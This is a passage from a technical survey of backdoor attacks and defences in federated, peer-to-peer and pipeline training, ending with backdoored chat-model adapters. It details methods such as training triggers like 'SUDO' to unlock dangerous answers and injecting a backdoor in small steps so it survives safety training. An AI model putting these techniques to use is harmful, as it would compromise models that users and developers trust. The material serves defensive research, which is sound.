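One of the remedies Li and colleagues considered is discarding a random share of the updates. This stops the disturbances from cancelling exactly, but enough of them still cancel to preserve the backdoor. In a test on digits, accuracy fell more noticeably than the attack success rate.

A server could also set a strict deadline for each round, since attackers need time to coordinate. For one CIFAR-10 network on a fast connection, an honest client needs an estimated 5.9 seconds per round and a malicious one 6.7, so a cutoff of about 6 seconds could separate them. This works only if all clients have nearly identical hardware and connections. Otherwise, the server would exclude honest clients with slow devices, along with their data.

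Adding central DP to local DP was more effective but ruined the model. At the strongest setting tested, with a central $\varepsilon$ of about 4.3, the ASR on digits fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, which is about chance. (The paper lists the weakest setting as 3.872 but says it provides almost no privacy, so it probably means 3,872.) The server adds noise to all updates, including RING's, but only honest updates also carry local noise.

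Reducing the clients' noise makes RING easier to detect but gives up some of the privacy the noise was there to provide.

### The trilemma of privacy, robustness and accuracy

The difficulty of combining local noise with robust aggregation has a theoretical basis. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove a lower bound on the training error of any method that provides both. They assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn the clients' data, so each honest client's messages must satisfy record-level DP. Fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and the honest clients' gradients differ by a bounded amount $G$. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, $m$ records per client and $d$ weights, the excess loss is at least of the order of

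$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The term with $d$ is the cost of privacy alone, and the term with $G^2$ is the cost of robustness alone, familiar from the lower bounds for clients with different data. The middle term arises only when a method must provide both.

The proof of the middle term uses a federation in which one client holds an unknown data set, $f$ clients hold only the value −1, and the rest hold only +1. Any $f$ clients could be the malicious ones, so the server cannot safely ignore the client with the unknown data and must estimate its average reasonably well. But that client's messages are differentially private, which limits the accuracy of any estimate, so the server has to accept some error.

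For large models, the middle term can be small compared with the term for privacy alone. The ratio is $f/d$, or one in 100,000 for ten attackers and a million weights. Achieving this ratio requires a suitable aggregation rule. Independent noise in a million weights makes honest updates lie far apart, although their spread in any single direction is modest. Allouah and colleagues therefore propose a rule that considers every group of $n - f$ updates and averages the group whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. Their upper bound on the middle term is $d$ times larger for the median and geometric median.

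Their rule matches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth losses with a single, well-curved minimum. The rule is impractical for large federations because 50 clients, ten of them attackers, form about 10 billion groups. The full lower bound also requires very strong privacy. For ten hospitals with 1,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.02, though the middle term alone needs only $\varepsilon$ below 1. The privacy budgets in the RING experiments do not meet these conditions. Like other bounds on average loss, the result does not show whether a particular backdoor will succeed.

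A model's error on new data is its training error plus its generalisation error, the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that more local noise can widen this gap when privacy is weak but narrows it when privacy is strong. The effect reverses roughly where malicious clients can no longer tell whether a particular record is in an honest client's data. This does not remove the trilemma, since a model that has learned almost nothing also has a small gap.

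Privacy and robustness conflict only when clients don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that the two help each other when a trusted server sees the exact data and only the published result must be private. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) proposes a compromise in which clients use shared random numbers to add correlated noise before robust aggregation. It reports much better accuracy than ordinary local DP, close to that of central DP, even if malicious clients collude with an untrusted server.

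### Where DP helps and where it hides attackers

| Who adds the noise | What the attacker can change | Effect on the backdoor | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, client-level | Anything on its own clients | Limits each client's influence | No client noise to imitate |
| Clients, record-level | Only its data | Weakens it if the noise is strong enough | Hides malicious updates |
| Clients, record-level | Its data and software | No reliable protection | Attackers can imitate the noise |

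Even compliant attackers can succeed if there are enough of them. In the early digit tests, local DP with $\varepsilon = 3$ limited one attacker among 24 selected clients to an ASR of 10%. With six attackers among 30 clients and $\varepsilon = 5$, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.6% without a detector, though their tests also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as the trigger. Li and colleagues did not test RING against client-level noise added by the clients, which might also provide cover.

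Central client-level DP suits phones if users trust the server. The noise in the average is inversely proportional to the number of selected clients, so for the same $\sigma$ and $S$ it is 100 times smaller with 1,000 phones than with ten hospitals. Naseri and colleagues found that central DP with $\varepsilon = 4.7$ left a two-class face classifier with 57% accuracy in a federation of ten clients. Hospitals are therefore more likely to choose record-level DP, which Xie and colleagues also consider better suited to small federations. If the hospitals add this noise themselves, it can hide a malicious member that sends updates in every round, though RING would need at least two members to collude.

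## Training without a central server and training language models

Hospitals that do not want to trust any single server can train without one. In peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised learning, each client trains its own copy of the model, sends it to a few other clients, and averages the copies it receives with its own. The clients are called nodes, and the nodes that a node exchanges models with are its neighbours. No node sees all the models, so each has to defend itself against backdoors by using the models its neighbours send.

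### How a backdoor spreads between neighbours

After local training, node $i$ computes its next model as

$$w_i^{\text{next}} = \sum_j p_{ij}\, w_j$$

where the sum covers the node itself and its neighbours, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model. A common choice for two neighbours is $p_{ij} = 1/(1 + \max(d_i, d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours node $i$ has. The node gives the remaining share to its own model.

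Suppose a hub is linked to four outer nodes that have no other links, so that every link has a share of 20%. If the hub is malicious, all four outer nodes take 20% of their next model from it. A malicious outer node directly affects only the hub, and its backdoor reaches the other three outer nodes a round later, at a share of 4%.

Honest nodes pass on a backdoor they never trained on. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) put one attacker among 16 nodes training on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate exceeded 60% on honest nodes and 80% on the attacker's direct neighbours.

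### Why the attacker's position matters

Without a central server, a backdoor's success can depend heavily on which clients are malicious, whereas a central server averages every update into one global model, so it makes no difference which client an attacker controls. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, compromised three of 60 nodes and multiplied their updates by ten. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, attackers at well-connected nodes were generally about twice as successful as attackers at random ones. Once training had converged, the backdoor worked wherever the attackers were. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network did nearly as well as one who could see all of it, with a final attack success rate of 98% compared with 99%.

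Syros and colleagues found that networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable. But their hub network had 576 links, compared with 166 and 360 in the other two networks, so the number of links may explain part of the difference.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, avoided this problem by comparing networks with similar numbers of links. They score a set $M$ of malicious nodes by how much the honest nodes $H$ are exposed to it over $T$ rounds:

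$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in M} (P^t)_{ik}$$

$P$ is the matrix of all the shares $p_{ij}$, and $(P^t)_{ik}$ is the share of node $k$'s model that reaches node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. In the example with a hub, the score over two rounds is 0.40 for the hub and 0.13 for an outer node. Each node's outgoing shares add up to 1, so the best positions are those from which the least influence flows back to the attackers. The attacker can calculate the score from the network without training anything. It picks nodes one at a time, then tries swapping them until no swap raises the score.

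The table shows the average ASR on honest nodes after 30 rounds when five of the 50 nodes were malicious. The attackers poisoned a fifth of their data and did not scale their updates.

| Network | Random nodes | Nodes with most neighbours | Optimised positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small, tightly linked groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| A few large hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
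| Links only between nearby nodes | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours worked well in networks with hubs or a core, but no better than choosing at random in the other two types of network. A defence tested only against randomly placed attackers can look much better than it is. But the optimised positions assume an attacker who knows the whole network and can compromise any node in it, which would be hard if the nodes were hospitals.

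### Clipping the neighbours' updates

Syros and colleagues adapted two standard defences to a network of 60 nodes, 10% of them malicious. With a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest values, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%. Clipping every update to the same maximum length helped only when the bound was so tight that accuracy suffered badly, and the ASR was still about 40%.

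They proposed two bounds instead. A node can trust its own update, so it clips that to a length of 1 but clips its neighbours' updates to 0.1. After 200 rounds, the ASR was 0% and accuracy was 96%. But they chose both bounds by trial and gave no rule for setting them on other data. In later tests by Biswas and colleagues, the ASR under this defence was between 9% and 58%, and accuracy was lower than with no defence.

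Rules that compare updates also have few updates to compare. A node with three neighbours has only four models, including its own, which is too few for Krum's guarantee.

### ARGUS: comparing triggers with a suspect's other neighbours

An attacker sends its model to several neighbours, so they can compare what they find in it. ARGUS, the detector in *Your Neighbors Know*, does this in two steps. First, a node searches each model it receives for a small patch that makes the model give a particular label to the node's own images, much as FLIP's clients do with the global model. If such a patch works often enough, the node flags the sender.

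This step alone produces many false alarms. A node that holds mostly pictures of cats sends a model that is biased towards "cat", so a neighbour can easily find a patch that makes the model label other images "cat". With very uneven data, nodes that relied on the search alone rejected over 80% of all updates.

In the second step, the node asks the sender's other neighbours for the patches they found. If the backdoor is real, their patches tend to have bright pixels in the same place, because they are all reconstructing the same trigger. In a false alarm, the patches depend on each node's own data and look like unrelated noise. The node rejects the model only if enough of the other patches resemble its own. It can set the threshold for resemblance before training by simulating pairs of random patterns. If it keeps rejecting a neighbour's models, it eventually excludes that neighbour from its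 average permanently.

The next table gives ASR followed by accuracy. Two of the 16 nodes were attackers, and each node had three neighbours. The trigger was a small square in the corner of each image. "Perfect detection" means rejecting all of the attackers' models and no others. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | Handwritten characters | Tiny ImageNet |
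|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% / 35.3% | 99.8% / 69.4% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
| Two clipping bounds | 29.3% / 31.0% | 57.7% / 68.0% | 9.4% / 20.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 17.8% / 41.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| ARGUS | 6.9% / 45.6% | 0.0% / 72.8% | 0.0% / 43.3% |
| Perfect detection | 0.1% / 48.4% | 0.0% / 73.5% | 0.0% / 48.2% |

ARGUS came close to perfect detection, and its lead over Multi-Krum was largest on the hardest data. But the attackers were conspicuous because they ignored the models they received, to protect the backdoor, and their own models drifted away from the rest. This drift also lowered everyone's accuracy, and Biswas and colleagues think it is why Multi-Krum did so well on two of the data sets. An attacker that kept averaging with its neighbours would be harder to detect by the distance between models.

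ARGUS works only if each sender has enough honest neighbours to confirm a real trigger, and if it requires enough confirmations that attackers cannot frame an honest node. When each node has three neighbours, only two others can confirm one neighbour's suspicion of a sender, so it is hard to meet both requirements. The method also looks for patches, so it does not cover semantic triggers such as striped cars. Language models need a different test because text has no pixels to adjust.

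### Adapters and backdoors in chat models

Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together rarely exchange the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB. Instead they usually train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

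$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 32,768 when $r = 4$, or 0.2% as many. Clients train, send and average only the weights in $A$ and $B$.

Splitting each adapter into two factors complicates detection. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged, so two adapters with different factors can behave identically. A detector that measures distances or directions should therefore compare the products.

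In instruction tuning, the usual form of this training, the model learns from pairs of requests and good answers. An attacker puts a trigger word in some of the requests and replaces their answers. The resulting model might refuse any request that contains the word, add a malicious link to its answers, or comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. A refusal is particularly easy to overlook because a well-behaved chat model also refuses some requests.

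### Poisoned data on honest clients

An attacker may not need to control any client. Companies train chat models on user conversations, crowdsourced answers and public data sets, and anyone can contribute poisoned examples to these. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied ten honest clients that unknowingly held such examples. When a tenth of the training data contained a trigger, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5% on two models with seven billion weights. The trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". With 2% of the data poisoned, the ASR still exceeded 70%.

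They attribute this to averaging. The affected clients' updates all contain a small push towards the backdoor, which averaging preserves, while differences peculiar to each client partly cancel. For example, if each of ten updates has a common component of 0.1 and an independent random one of 0.3, the average keeps the 0.1 but reduces the random part to about 0.09.

Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to 0% as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Both failed beyond that point because poisoned updates were then typical.

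*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which all 25 clients held data that was 10% poisoned. Across four question-answering data sets and four kinds of trigger, the ASR was above 90% in 12 of 16 tests with Krum and 13 of 16 with FreqFed. Most of the remaining tests used a trigger spread over several parts of the prompt, which was sometimes weak even without a defence.

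### ProtegoFed: filtering the data

Unlike the server, a client can look at its own training examples. ProtegoFed has the clients remove the poisoned ones before training begins.

Each client computes each training example's gradient for one small part of the adapter, the matrix $B$ in the last layer. It converts these gradients to the frequency domain, as FreqFed does with whole models, and groups the examples by similarity. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all train the model to give the same answer. If the groups are not clearly separate, the client keeps all the examples.

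A client with little data, or with more poisoned than clean data, may pick the wrong group as the clean one. Each client therefore sends the centre of its largest group to the server. The server groups these centres and sends back the centre of the largest group. Every client adds this point to its own data, groups the data again, and keeps only the examples in the same group as that point.

This procedure found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples in the 16 tests and reduced the ASR to 0% in every test. The examples it missed were too few to create a backdoor. In the worst case, the clients missed 8% of the poison, which was less than 1% of the data, and a backdoor only began to appear when about 2% of the data was poisoned. The exchange with the server helped most when the poison was unevenly spread across clients. In one test, where 60% of the clients held mostly poisoned data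 from two different attackers, the clients found 11% of the poisoned examples on their own and 99% with the server's help.

The filtering took only about 13 seconds in one test and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on entirely clean data. But in the test where the filter missed the most poisoned examples, the reported scores imply that about a quarter of the data the clients removed was clean. Each federation trained on a single data set of similar questions. An honest organisation with unusual text could lose more clean data, because the filter treats the group near the common centre as clean.

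ProtegoFed fails if one attacker's poisoned data make up the majority of the data on every client. A malicious client could also skip the filter, so Zhao, Hu and colleagues recommend combining ProtegoFed with a defence that checks updates.

### CHORUS: questioning a neighbour's adapter

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) addresses malicious nodes in networks without a server. The network had 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. One node was the attacker and trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Its neighbours seemed unaffected for about ten rounds, but when training ended after 24 rounds, their average attack success rate was between 48% and 63%, depending on the model and data.

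In the CHORUS defence, each node runs two tests on the adapters it receives and rejects any that fail either one.

The first test relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in the prompt. The node picks an arbitrary probe word, shows the adapter an example of a request with that word being refused, and then asks a harmless question containing the word. A backdoored adapter is much more likely to copy the refusal than a clean one, even though the probe word is not the attacker's trigger. The nodes that received the adapter share their scores and reject it if most of them got refusals on more than 25% of their prompts.

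The second test looks for a memorised answer. The nodes collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing and measure how much an example in the prompt makes each phrase $y$ more likely:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{without})\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the logarithm of the probability that adapter $\theta$ gives to the phrase, divided by the phrase's length. A clean adapter gives the attacker's refusal a low probability without the example and a much higher one with it, so $\Delta$ is large. An adapter that has memorised the refusal already gives it a high probability, so the example hardly changes it. The receiving node divides the $\Delta$ of the sender's adapter by that of its own and rejects the sender's adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, $\Delta$ for the attacker's refusal was −0.08 with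 the attacker's adapter and 1.07 with the receiving node's, a ratio of −0.07.

CHORUS detected the attacker's adapter in every round and reduced the neighbours' attack success rate to at most 2.2%, about what perfect detection achieves. It wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, modified for the same network, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones.

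Training took three to four times as long with CHORUS, and the second test accounted for 73% of the time spent on checks. The second test added little in the main experiment, where the first test alone kept the ASR just as low. In a single training run, it did help against an attacker who trained specifically to pass the first test. That attacker's refusal scores had fallen below the 25% threshold by round 15, but the second test still caught the attacker.

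Both tests involve refusals and an attacker who uses one fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests produces no refusal to copy, and its answers vary, so there may be no phrase to recover. The defence also needs most of every node's neighbours to be honest. Every node in these networks had the same number of neighbours, so the tests do not show what happens when the attacker is a hub.

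### Pipeline training: when each node holds different layers

A model may be too large for one participant's hardware. In pipeline training, each node holds only some of the layers, called a stage. It receives intermediate results (activations) from the previous stage, processes them and passes them on. Corrections then travel through the stages in reverse order.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a node in the middle of the pipeline can plant a backdoor, even though it sees neither the input text nor the output text and so cannot poison the data. They divided a model with one billion weights into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage.

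The attacker prepares in advance. Starting from the same public base model, it trains a private copy to answer dangerous requests if they end with the word "SUDO", and changes only the layers of its own stage. The difference between these layers and the original ones is the backdoor direction $v$. During the real training, it adds a tenth of this difference to its stage every 25 steps, ten times in all:

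$$S \leftarrow S + 0.1\,v$$

The rest of the model still learned its task, answering questions about finance, and the validation loss hardly changed. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of dangerous prompts without the attack, but to only 6% with the attack and the trigger. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of prompts. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training erased the backdoor.

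Most of the earlier defences, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FLAME and AlignIns, need several updates to the same weights, so they cannot work if only one node holds each stage. Norm clipping also fails, because the attacker changes its own layers directly and never submits an update that someone else could shorten. Defenders can still test the assembled model and fine-tune it afterwards. If several pipelines train side by side and average matching stages, defenders could also compare the nodes that hold the same layers.

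The experiment used one small model, and the attacker knew which layers it would receive. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes one possible starting point, using trusted verifier nodes to inspect the activations and gradients passing between stages. The verifiers can locate a node that sends corrupted results. However, a backdoored stage can produce ordinary activations on ordinary text, and the verifiers are unlikely to see the trigger during training.

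### What open training runs check

Some projects now train language models over the internet with unvetted volunteers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scores participants. Its designers used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion weights.

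In the larger run, a validator quickly checks that each participant is active and has an up-to-date copy of the model. It tests a sample of participants more closely, measuring how much each one's update lowers the model's loss on some of the training text assigned to that participant and on random text. An update that helps more with the random text earns a negative score, because the participant probably did not train on its assigned text. The validator keeps a running ranking of participants and selects the contributors for each round. The system also rescales updates relative to their median length.

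These checks target idle, outdated or careless participants. Only the rescaling also works against backdoors, and it mainly stops model replacement in a single round. The loss test contains no triggers, so a participant who trains properly on the assigned text and adds a small share of poisoned examples would still lower the loss on that text and could earn a good score. A good score also gets the participant selected again, and an attacker needs repeated selection to plant a backdoor through many updates of ordinary size.
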